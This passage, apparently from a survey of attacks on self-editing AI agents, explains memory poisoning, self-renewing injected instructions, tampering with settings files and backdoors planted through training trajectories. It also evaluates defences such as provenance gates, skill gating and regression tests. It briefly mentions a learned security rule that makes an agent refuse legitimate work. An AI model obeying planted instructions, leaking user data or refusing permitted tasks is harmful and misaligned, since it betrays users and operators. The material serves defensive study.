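As a defence, Liao and colleagues gave the agent a record of which skills had influenced each saved file. A separate model compared the agent's proposed actions with the user's request and the original documents, then advised the agent, which made the final decision. Across three agent set-ups, the defence cut the attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9%, while the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed rose from 79.6% to 87.5%.

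## Poisoned memory, settings and model weights

A self-editing agent may store what it learns in its memory, its settings and instruction files, or its model's weights instead of in a skill. Attackers can still use requests, web pages and records of past work as inputs. The storage location changes how the stored item affects later tasks and how easily an operator can find and remove it.

### Getting into an agent's memory

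An agent's memory contains facts, user preferences and records of past tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes its use with two equations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the search ρ finds the entries cₜ that fit the user's request xₜ in Mₜ₋₁, the memory left by the previous session. After the session, the update U uses the trajectory τₜ to produce the new memory Mₜ. Many systems search by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for similar texts.

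A skill evolver usually compares a batch of trajectories, but U runs after every session, so a single planted item may be enough. The item has no effect until the search returns it, and most of the effort in a memory attack goes into making that happen.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first attack of this kind and is now mainly of historical interest. It assumes an attacker who can write records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base and inspect the model that computes the embeddings. The attacker searches for a trigger phrase that gives any request containing it an unusual embedding, close to those of the planted records. The agent then retrieves those records when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise.

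Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, but across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, the search returned them 82% of the time, and the attacker's intended outcome followed 63% of the time. The paper's headline success rate of over 80% matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of harmful outcomes. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the victim's request.

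*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access to the agent's memory. The attacker sends only ordinary requests, but must share one memory with the victim. In one example, the attacker wants a hospital agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

The attacker asks about the first patient and adds a false explanation that links that patient to a second one. The agent repeats this link in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then repeats the request, shortening the explanation each time. The agent keeps making the link because its search now returns the records it stored earlier. The last records pair a normal-looking question with the second patient's data, so a real question about the first patient is likely to match them.

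The planted reasoning appeared in the agent's answers to 98.2% of the attacker's requests and, later, to 76.8% of the victims' requests. The rate for victims ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% on a shopping test. The agents all ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old models.

The memories in these tests also started with at most four records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, attack success on that hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and on the shopping test. The questions in the first database were short and differed little from patient to patient, so searches could return honest records about other patients instead of the planted ones. How much a large memory protects an agent therefore depends on how similar its users' requests are.

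*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) targets ordinary requests that contain no trigger. The attacker supplies a document containing code, such as a software project's README file. The agent runs the code, which creates a memory store with 100 normal records and 10 that present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check, as past successes. Across 12 routine data-analysis requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were unsafe. The agent searched by both wording and meaning, so an unsafe record had to rank highly in only one of the two searches.

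This result measures what the agent retrieved, not what it did. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, MemoryGraft succeeded on 52.6% of maths problems, which is better evidence of harm. The attack also depends on the agent running code from a stranger's document. That is a generous assumption, because an attacker could use such an agent to do damage more quickly than by editing its memory.

### Zombie Agents: memories that renew themselves

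An attacker without an account or a way to supply files may still be able to publish a web page that the agent will read. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied such attacks on web agents. According to Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory*, the agents kept raw trajectories as their memory, and the tested models included GPT-5.2. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that viewing one manipulated product page could poison the memory and affect later tasks on other websites. Agents were up to eight times more susceptible when the site malfunctioned, for example by dropping clicks or garbling text. An attacker who controls the page could presumably cause these faults on purpose.

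*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how an instruction planted this way can stay in memory. In the paper's example, a company's support agent looks for a fix online and reads the attacker's page, which looks like a troubleshooting guide. The agent saves part of the page as a procedure that worked. Days later, another employee opens an unrelated support ticket. The agent finds the procedure in its memory and sends parts of the ticket to the attacker.

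The attacker can't see the memory or the users' requests. The planted text must also survive the agent's routine memory maintenance, which differs between two common designs.

The first design, a sliding window, keeps only the most recent history. If the window holds ten steps, an instruction the agent reads only once disappears after ten more. The planted text therefore instructs the agent to return to the attacker's page as part of every task. If the agent does so at least once every ten steps, a fresh copy enters the window before the old one drops out.

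The second design stores everything in a database but retrieves only entries that match the current request. An instruction the agent saved while shopping for shoes might never come up when it books a flight. The attacker therefore surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common topics, so some copy of it resembles almost any request.

Yang, He and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. They first gave the agent tasks that led it to the malicious page, then 20 unrelated tasks. With a sliding-window memory, the planted text remained throughout the unrelated tasks, while ordinary injected instructions soon disappeared. With a database memory, the agent stored about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the search returned 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

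The database test needed 300 visits to the malicious page, far more than most agents would make, while the sliding-window test needed only three. The paper also describes a medical agent and a shopping agent that become infected after a single visit, but gives no success rates for them.

The agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of the later tasks when it saved its raw history, about 12% when it saved written reflections, and 3% to 15% when it saved refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues argue that even 15% leaves the agent fundamentally vulnerable, because a command that gets through becomes a permanent rule. But summarising protects an agent mostly against crude attacks. The text planted in their study was an openly worded order that a summary could easily drop as irrelevant. PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack disguise the harmful step as part of the work, and it often survives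 distillation.

Three defences that add warnings or markers to the agent's prompt lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60%. But self-renewal makes the agent visit the same unfamiliar address during every task, which leaves an obvious pattern in its network logs. Blocking that address would stop the renewal in a sliding window but wouldn't remove the copies in a database.

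### What newer tests add

Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Several have appeared since. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,227 hand-checked test cases. *MemoryDojo* lets the attacker alter a tool result in one session, then tracks the effect through later sessions in which the user's requests and the tools are all genuine.

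*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve memories more readily, but that this also gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

Other recent attacks need little access. *InjecMEM* (2026) needs a single interaction to steer later answers towards an output the attacker chose. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user asks the agent a harmless question about a document that contains a hidden rule. The agent saves the rule, and when the user later asks it to create a calendar event, it also invites the attacker. *Hidden in Memory* describes a less noticeable method, in which a document or web page leads an assistant to store a false fact about its user instead of a command.

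### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

The best evidence of real-world memory poisoning concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 legitimate companies, meant to plant a promotional memory. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

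Most major assistants accept links that fill in a prompt. A company puts such a link behind a button that offers to summarise an article. When the user clicks it, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included passages of marketing copy. Free software tools generate these buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill.

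The instruction reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A defence that treats web pages as untrusted but user input as trusted would let it through. A provenance record would have to show that the text came from a link, because naming only the user would be misleading.

Microsoft counted attempts to poison assistants' memories, so its findings show that ordinary companies are trying to do this, but not how many users' assistants now give biased advice. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its account of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

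Most public evidence of attacks with more harmful goals comes from demonstrations. AlgeriaTech describes one by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a web page planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The instructions survived restarts and caused the agent to secretly send out the user's conversation history.

### Settings and instruction files

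Some agents run on the user's machine and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files, which they may edit as part of their work. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) call these files the agent's self-state and ask what the operating system can do once an attacker controls the agent's decisions, for example through prompt injection.

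The study classifies attacks along four axes:

- Target: memory, instructions or configuration.
- Mechanism: modifying content, adding to it, deleting it, or changing a file's permissions so that the agent can no longer read it.
- Size: a whole file, a large passage, about a line, or at most four bytes.
- Timing: a single change, a change during a busy period, a change during a quiet one, or many small changes spread over time.

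Fixing the timing at a single change leaves 23 combinations. Memory and instructions have nine each: four sizes of modification, three of addition, one deletion and one change of permissions. Configuration has five because the study excludes additions and deletions there. Chen, Denis and colleagues turned the 23 combinations into 43 concrete file operations.

Suppose an agent may adjust its own settings file. On Monday it changes the number of search results from 5 to 9. On Tuesday an attacker has it change the number of payments it can make without approval from 5 to 9. In both cases, the same program changes one character in the same file. In the study's notation,

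π(a) = π(ℓ)

where a is the attacker's write, ℓ is a legitimate one, and π is the information that a security mechanism receives: who acted, on which file, with what kind of operation, and details such as the change in size. A mechanism that uses only π must allow both writes or block both. This limit doesn't apply to every possible defence, because a program that read the new text or knew the agent's current task might tell the two apart.

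The test used a simplified version of OpenClaw, with 55 attack runs and 60 normal ones. In 35 of the attack runs, malicious messages, files or tool results led the model to make the change. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the file operation directly. The table shows how four detectors performed.

| Detector | What it examines | Attack runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
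| AIDE | Differences between files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Size, timing and related features of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged every normal run that changed the agent's files and no other normal runs, so it detected changes whether or not they were malicious. The decision tree raised few false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. System logs correctly showed which file was altered and which program altered it in all 21 attacks that the researchers compared with a matching normal run. The logs showed the same for all 21 normal runs, so they can help investigators trace a change but can't be used to raise an alarm.

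Making the memory file read-only still let the agent delete or replace it. Three stronger Linux controls stopped all six kinds of change tested, but they had a similar drawback, because they also blocked updates that the operator had approved. Backups worked better, as long as the agent couldn't reach them. Protected copies restored the files after all eight attacks in one test, but an attack that also targeted backups deleted the unprotected copies. Restoring a backup also discards any legitimate changes made since it was saved, and somebody has to know which copy predates the attack.

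### Poisoned training data and model weights

Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning its model, which means training it further on examples. To get enough examples, they may have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the teacher's trajectories. An agent can also fill both roles by training on its own trajectories.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways of planting a backdoor through this process:

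- Poisoned demonstrations: the attacker contributes some of the trajectories. In these, an agent that encounters the trigger sends the user's data to the attacker.
- A backdoored base model: the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- A poisoned environment: the attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses. Hidden instructions there make the teacher perform the harmful action, and the trajectory enters the training data.

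An attack succeeded on a task if the agent sent the user's data to the attacker's address when the trigger was present. All three methods had success rates above 80%. The table shows how the success rate depended on the number of poisoned demonstrations when the student was the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

| Training data | Poisoned examples | Approximate share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
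| Retail tasks with tools, about 4,000 examples | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web browsing, about 45,000 examples | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On the retail tasks, adding 20 more poisoned examples made the attack succeed almost every time, when before it had almost never worked. The web dataset was about eleven times larger, but the attack needed only a few times as many poisoned examples. This suggests that a larger dataset gives less protection than its size implies, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Boisvert and colleagues cite concurrent work by Souly and colleagues (2025), which likewise found that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to compromise language models in general.

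How often the attack works also depends on the trigger. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger that read like normal page text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random codes of the same length.

Further training didn't reliably remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoored base models still leaked data in over 90% of airline customer-service tasks and in all the web tasks. These models had been trained on data that was 25% to 50% poisoned, so their backdoors may have been unusually strong. A second test took a model trained on 5% poisoned data and used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing clean tasks. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, but attack success stayed at about 99.7%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the reward never penalised the backdoor.

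The poisoned environment is the most relevant case for self-editing agents, because the attacker never touches the training data. The trigger in this test was the injected instruction itself, which the student models already obeyed 17% of the time on the retail tasks and 41% of the time on the web tasks before training. After training, attack success rose to 100% on the retail tasks, with 5% of the data poisoned, and to 91.7% on the web tasks, with 2.3% poisoned.

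Boisvert and colleagues also had four safety models screen the training data. The best of them caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which is between the number at which the attack barely worked and the number at which it worked almost every time. On the retail data, the model that caught the most poisoned examples found only 20.8% of them and flagged half the clean ones.

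The students had 3 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have, and the researchers trained each one themselves. Nobody tested an agent that keeps retraining itself as it works. Such an agent might collect poisoned examples faster, since a backdoored teacher would also leak data in later trajectories.

### Comparing the places where an edit can land

| Where the edit is stored | Can a person read it? | What does removal take? | Whom can it affect? |
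|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes, but a plausible name can hide its purpose | Deleting the skill and everything derived from it | Everyone who shares the library, on matching tasks |
| Memory | Usually, but there may be thousands of entries | Deleting every copy and blocking the source | One user, or everyone who shares the memory, when the search returns it |
| Settings and instruction files | Yes, but the change may be a single character | Restoring a protected backup, which loses later changes | Everyone who uses that installation |
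| The agent's own code | Yes | Returning to an earlier version | Users of that agent and its descendants |
| Model weights | No | Going back to a clean model and retraining on clean data | Everyone who uses the model or one built from it |

Memory is probably the easiest of these to poison, because the agent may save a web page's text after one visit. However, an assistant's user can often read and delete the entries. A backdoor in the weights is the hardest to find and remove, but the attacker has to reach a training process to plant it, and most agents in use don't retrain their models.

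A harmful edit can also spread into a model's weights through the trajectories used to train it. In the poisoned environment, text on a web page entered a trajectory, and training on that trajectory changed a model's weights. A memory that made an agent leak data during every task would fill its trajectories with examples of leaking. If the operator then trained a model on them, clearing the memory would no longer be enough to stop the leaks. Before training on an agent's past work, an operator therefore needs to check the agent's memory and the trajectories that memory has already influenced.

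## Checking, limiting and undoing self-edits

An operator can intervene at several stages as a lesson from one task becomes a skill that guides other users' work. The operator can reject the evidence, decline to turn it into a rule, test the new skill, release it to a few users first, restrict what it may do, or withdraw it later. Timing matters because information is lost along the way. An operator checking incoming records can consider who supplied them, but one checking the finished skill may have only its text.

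### Deciding what may count as evidence

Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish between storing something and acting on it, and they would apply that distinction as soon as evidence arrives. For example, an agent can record that a customer expects automatic refunds without adopting them as a procedure.

Their survey describes AuthMem-Bench, which tests whether stored claims keep a record of their source's authority. Plain-language notes about the source reduced forbidden actions but didn't eliminate them. Structured labels worked better. In one set-up, they cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%.

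A label that names only the writer isn't enough, because the agent itself may have written the poisoned entry. *MemLineage* (2026) describes an attacker who plants material in outside sources and waits for the agent to combine it into a new memory, which the agent then signs as its own with a genuine signature. MemLineage therefore also stores a graph of which entries the model drew on to write each new one. Chen, Jiang and colleagues make the same point about poisoned skills, which really do come from the operator's own evolver.

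### Counting independent supporters

Chen, Jiang and colleagues piloted a "provenance-diversity gate" that uses this kind of record to check whether independent users support a pattern. It accepts a lesson only if the supporting records come from at least three users and three clusters (groups of accounts or records that seem to share an origin). It rejects a lesson if one source supplies most of the support, and it penalises records with very similar wording.

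In the pilot, three of the 30 records in each batch were poisoned with a data-leaking behaviour. Without the gate, the behaviour reached the skill in all 25 runs. The gate blocked all 25 poisoned candidates and accepted the one genuine lesson in the test, which had support from five varied sessions.

This checks that the rule works as written more than it tests detection, because all 25 poisoned candidates came from a single cluster. The researchers also assumed that the system already knew which records supported which lesson, but an evolver that turns 30 records into one skill may not keep track of those sources. With only one genuine lesson tested, the results don't show how often the gate would reject useful lessons.

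Coordinated fake users could defeat the gate. Three poisoned records are enough in this setting, so an attacker with three accounts could supply one from each. No account would then provide a majority, and the outcome would depend on how well the system detects related accounts and texts. Chen, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get extra accounts. In a company where every account belongs to an employee, the attacker would need accomplices or stolen logins. On a free public service, extra accounts may be very easy to get.

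The gate also slows legitimate learning. A fix that only two people have needed would have to wait until a third person needed it, and a personal assistant with one user could never satisfy the rule. The gate also cannot detect when honest users' agents are repeating a skill that is already poisoned. To address this, Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern still appears when agents work without the skill.

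Chen, Feng and colleagues add that the system should first reject any candidate that lacks the required authority, scope or source record, and only then rank the rest by usefulness. Otherwise, a candidate that fails these requirements can be accepted because it scores highly.

### Three tiers before a skill goes live

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, test each new skill before the agent can use it, which they call pre-commit gating. They studied accidental flaws rather than attacks, and distinguish three levels of contamination. Let R(M) be the agent's success rate on a task when it has the skills in M. Adding a set of skills A changes that rate by

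g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M)

- Individual contamination: one skill does harm by itself, so g({s}) < 0.
- Combinatorial contamination: two skills are harmless separately but conflict when used together, so g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0. One skill might save results in a temporary folder, for instance, while another empties that folder.
- Systemic contamination: as the library grows, overall success rises to a peak and then falls.

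A new skill starts in the Cold tier, where the agent can't see it. To reach the Warm tier, it must have the right format, not lower success on 14 held-out tasks, and pass a language model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The Hot tier contains the skills the agent uses. The system fills it by repeatedly adding the Warm skill that most improves the set's joint performance, and stops when no remaining skill helps.

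Shang and colleagues compared this with an agent that kept every skill. Both learned for five rounds from 50 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. An agent with three handwritten skills solved 46% of the tasks.

| Round | Solved without the gate | Skills in use | Solved with the gate | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
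| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Removing the replay on held-out tasks lowered the final score the most, by 10 points. Removing the joint selection lowered it by 8 points, removing the model's review by 4, and removing the format check by 2.

The scores overstate the agents' ability because the agents were tested on the same 50 tasks they learned from. On 25 separate tasks, the gated skills raised success from 32% to 44%. On 200 short command-line tasks, the gated agent solved 69.0% and the ungated one 65.5%, a much smaller gap than the final 22 points on the original tasks. The ungated agent's fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks, so its peak is less certain than the 22-point gap.

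A planted backdoor could probably pass these checks. Without its trigger, it doesn't lower success, and the replay accepts a tie. The joint selection requires an improvement, but an attacker's rule can be part of an otherwise useful skill. The model's review might catch it, although a similar judge flagged few of the skills that SkillX made from SkillJack's disguised records. Small test sets also miss rare faults. If a skill breaks one task in 50, there is about a 75% chance (0.98¹⁴) that a random set of 14 tasks includes none that it breaks.

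The gate also rejects some harmless skills, which may be why the gated agent was slightly behind in round 2. Each replay requires running the agent again on the held-out tasks, but by the end the gated agent used about a fifth fewer tokens per task because its library was smaller.

### Testing an edit against past behaviour

An edit can raise the average score and still break something that other users rely on. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each skill its own tests. A language model writes eight of them from the skill's past successes and failures. Some check the answer, some that a necessary step took place, and others that a known failure hasn't returned.

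The system runs these tests on every proposed change to the skill. It rejects a change if the critical tests that the change fails make up more than half of all the tests. Otherwise, the evolver gets up to three attempts to repair it. In one example, an edit gave a search skill a better ranking method but dropped the step that removes duplicate passages. Many answers stayed the same, so checking answers alone could have missed the problem. A test for the missing step caught it, and the repaired skill had both the step and the new method.

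The tests stay fixed during a repair, so the evolver can't influence them. Of the repaired edits that passed, 24% damaged earlier abilities when new tests were written for each candidate, compared with 9% when the tests were fixed.

Across four evolution methods and three benchmarks, accuracy on old tasks ended 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than without the tests. Accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower, and the computing overhead was about 14%. In an audit of 600 edits, half of them harmful, the method missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of the others.

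The tests also helped people review edits. Eighteen graduate students judged edits correctly 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text, and 84.6% of the time when they also saw the tests. That matters for an agent like Hermes, whose owner can choose to approve each change by hand.

Yi and colleagues say they haven't established that their method protects against adversarial inputs. Its tests come from the agent's own past runs, so new skills, which made up 18% of all proposals, enter the library untested. If the system accepted poisoned runs as correct, a test could also protect the planted behaviour and block its removal. Similarly, when Yi and colleagues recorded the faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct, the tests blocked 31% of the correct fixes. Letting the system drop a test that contradicted a known right answer reduced this to 8%, but known answers are rare in everyday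 work.

Damage can also build up over many edits that each pass their own tests. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard that reruns all its test cases under all the rules currently in force. The check fails if any case gets worse by a set amount, even if others improve. But the guard measures task performance, so it would miss a loss of safety that leaves performance unchanged.

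Chen, Feng and colleagues propose comparing the old and new agents on fixed probe tasks. The new agent might complete every task as before but no longer ask for confirmation, or it might refuse fewer harmful requests. If an edit caused such a change, they would narrow it, quarantine it or send it for review.

A backdoor will still go undetected unless one of the probes contains its trigger, since Luo and colleagues built theirs to leave all other behaviour unchanged. An operator might improve the odds of detection by taking probes from the batch that produced the edit, because the trigger must have appeared there for the evolver to learn it. The operator would have to remove any teaching examples first, as these can make even a clean agent perform the extra action. If the old and new skills then behaved differently, that would be a warning, even if both completed the task. None of these studies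 tested this method.

### Releasing an edit in stages

*HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a system with a gate that rejects edits that copy test answers or add too many examples. An edit that passes every check takes effect immediately. Chen, Jiang and colleagues instead recommend a staged rollout, with skill versions that an operator can reverse. The operator might start with a few users, or with tasks in which the agent can't move money.

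Staging limits how many people a bad edit can reach, but it reveals only faults that occur during the trial. Suppose a trigger appears in one task in 1,000 and the trial covers 200 tasks. The chance of seeing the trigger at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait for the trial to end. Longer trials catch more faults but also delay useful edits.

### Cutting unsafe steps out of a skill

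Rejecting a whole skill also discards its useful parts, so SafeEvolve, a defence tested in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tries to remove only the unsafe steps. When the evolver proposes a skill, a critic model reads it and its history, gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. Another model may delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. The repaired version replaces the original if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If the repair fails, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.

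SafeEvolve also ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent uses them. After a harmful outcome, it adds a mark against every skill the agent retrieved for that task. It retires any skill with enough marks or a high enough risk score.

The study compared SafeEvolve with several alternatives on OpenClaw, using two evolution methods. The table shows results for the harmless tasks that each agent did in a new session after the harmful ones.

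| Defence | Tasks with harm | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only signals of usefulness | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper, which uses safety skills and a separate watcher | 7.3% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw, which applies security rules to OpenClaw | 4.7% | 24.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
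| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differ by only one task on harm, with six harmful cases for SafeEvolve and seven for SecureClaw. Agents with SecureClaw also completed 90 tasks, compared with 61 for SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve has a clearer advantage in how rarely agents retrieved unsafe skills, which could matter if an agent without other protections later inherits the library.

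Most of the lost usefulness comes from retirement. When the researchers switched it off, agents completed 60.7% of the 150 tasks, and harm occurred in two more of them. SafeEvolve-UP, a gentler version, replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair and puts doubtful skills in a reversible quarantine. It recovered most of the lost usefulness but also led to two more harmful outcomes.

SafeEvolve did little to stop agents from carrying out the original harmful requests, which succeeded 66.0% of the time with it and 70.4% without it. It can also count only the harm it detects, so it might never mark the skill in the invoice attack, where the requested edit succeeds and nobody complains. The attacker in this study knew nothing about the defence.

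### Limiting what a stored item may do

An operator can also add an edit to the library but limit its influence. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest several levels of influence instead of a choice between allowing and blocking an item. The agent might read one item without acting on it, use another to plan, and use a third to fill in a payment form only after a person confirms. This extends the principle of least privilege to stored state.

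MAPLE-Guard, one of the systems in their survey, applies such checks when agents write, retrieve or share memories. Its developers reported that attack success fell from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another. These results measure how well the system blocks attacks and don't show whether it can repair damage that has already spread.

Ying and colleagues tried two filters against SkillJack: a language model that reviews each skill before storage, and a monitor that blocks actions matching a fixed list of risky patterns. On SkillX, the attack got through in 1 of 15 tasks with the review alone, none with the monitor alone, and 2 with both.

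Ying and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between the filters. The review removed some poisoned skills, so the system chose other skills for the same tasks, and these led to actions that didn't match the monitor's list. An operator therefore can't assume that a monitor tuned on one library will work as well after another filter changes that library. However, the evidence for interference is thin, because the difference between zero and two successes in 15 could easily be chance. Even zero successes in 15 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

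On Anything2Skill, the same monitor failed in 17 of 20 tasks because distillation had reworded the actions. After Ying and colleagues expanded the list from 16 patterns to 54, it failed in four, and adding the review reduced that to one. They wrote the new patterns after seeing which actions the monitor had missed, so the improvement doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. They didn't measure how often it blocks legitimate actions on SkillX, or test an attacker who knew about the filters.

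*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the attacker had three rounds to refine attacks against the finished version of SkillSonar, a guard that works while the agent runs. With the guard, the success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks in a category called specification integrity.

A defence that learns from experience also needs protection. The security rule that Noor and Jiang planted in SED still blocked the attack it was learned from, so a test of whether the defence stopped that attack would have passed while users found the agent refusing legitimate work.

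### Removing a skill and its descendants

Shang and colleagues argue for checking skills in advance because deleting a bad one later recovers little. The evolver writes new skills with existing ones in view, so a flaw can pass into later skills that never mention its source. They express this as

R(M \ {s}) < R(M \ ({s} ∪ desc(s)))

where s is the flawed skill and desc(s) contains every later skill that the evolver wrote with s in its context. The inequality means that an agent does worse after losing only the flawed skill than after losing that skill and all its descendants.

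In their example, the evolver used a skill for resolving Git conflicts to derive two more, for merging and rebasing, which are two ways of combining changes. After the researchers deleted the original skill, the two derived skills remained, and the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks. In the family tree below, the fourth skill and the effects on the number of tasks solved are invented.

- Resolve conflicts: flawed, costs one task
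  - Merge changes: inherited the flaw, costs two tasks
  - Rebase changes: inherited the flaw, costs two tasks
    - Prepare a release: sound, gains one task

Deleting only the first skill recovers one task, while deleting all four recovers five and loses one, a net gain of four. Cleaning the whole lineage is therefore better here, as Shang and colleagues predict. But if the release skill had gained five tasks instead of one, deleting all four would have produced no net gain. The inequality holds only if the inherited damage outweighs the useful lessons deleted with it, whereas Shang and colleagues say it holds whenever a descendant has inherited the flaw.

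In an experiment by Shang and colleagues, the ungated agent's score fell by 12.3 points between round 3 and round 5. Removing eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 points, and removing their descendants as well brought the total recovered to 6.7. Shang and colleagues say that no later operation can recover the remaining 5.6 points.

That claim is too strong, because an operator who had saved the round 3 library could restore it and lose only what the agent learned in the last two rounds. The experiment is better evidence that deleting items from a damaged library is a poor substitute for keeping earlier copies.

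Removing a poisoned skill and all its descendants requires records that, according to Shang and colleagues, existing skill libraries don't keep. They also define descendants very broadly. If the evolver reads the whole library each time it runs, every later skill counts as a descendant, and a full clean-up would delete everything the agent has learned since the poisoned skill was added.

More selective repair may be possible. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) studied memories that become wrong when an earlier fact changes. Its system used a language model's record of which memories depended on which to repair 97% to 100% of the wrong ones, while leaving alone 44% to 45% of all descendants (memories derived from the changed fact). In a further test, the system recomputed 44% to 57% fewer memories, and its accuracy stayed close to that of a repair with perfect knowledge. The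 tests used ordinary corrections rather than attacks, and an attacker might be able to hide the dependencies.

Even deleting the right items may not be enough. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case where three poisoned memories held the same wrong conclusion at different levels of abstraction. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent again produced a wrong answer. A full reset also failed, because it removed useful context. The paper's own method reran the steps that had relied on the poisoned memories and recovered the right answer. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious records and reinforcing the others.

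Chen, Feng and colleagues note that there is still little evidence on repairing descendants. SafeEvolve retires skills, which they count as evidence of repair for the skill itself but not for anything derived from it. The counter-prompt and signed quarantine used against self-poisoning likewise prevent new infections but don't repair old copies.

Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend quarantining a suspect item and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other affected items. The operator should then test the items known to derive from it and list any stores that nobody could inspect. This clean-up can't reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

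## Treating every input as hostile by default

Most checks that developers put on self-edits work as filters. They accept an input unless something about it looks suspicious, and an edit that passes gets the same authority as any other. An operator can instead assume that an attacker may have written any task, skill, trajectory or score that comes from outside. Such an operator doesn't give an edit more authority because it has proved useful, and builds the system to stay safe even when a poisoned edit gets through.

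Treating every input as hostile means planning for the attacks that scanners and tests miss. The operator may still use those checks and may accept nearly all inputs, since the approach doesn't assume that most are malicious. If a scanner overlooks the hidden rule in the invoice attack, an operator who relied on the scanner loses the money. If the operator had also made the agent ask a person before changing any payment account, the rule would instead produce an odd request for confirmation.

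Outside input has to include much of the agent's own work. In the invoice attack, the solver writes every trajectory itself, but the attacker's requests determine what those trajectories contain. For an agent that rewrites its own code, treating every input as hostile means that benchmark scores can be used to rank candidate edits but not to approve them.

### When an edit is worth the risk

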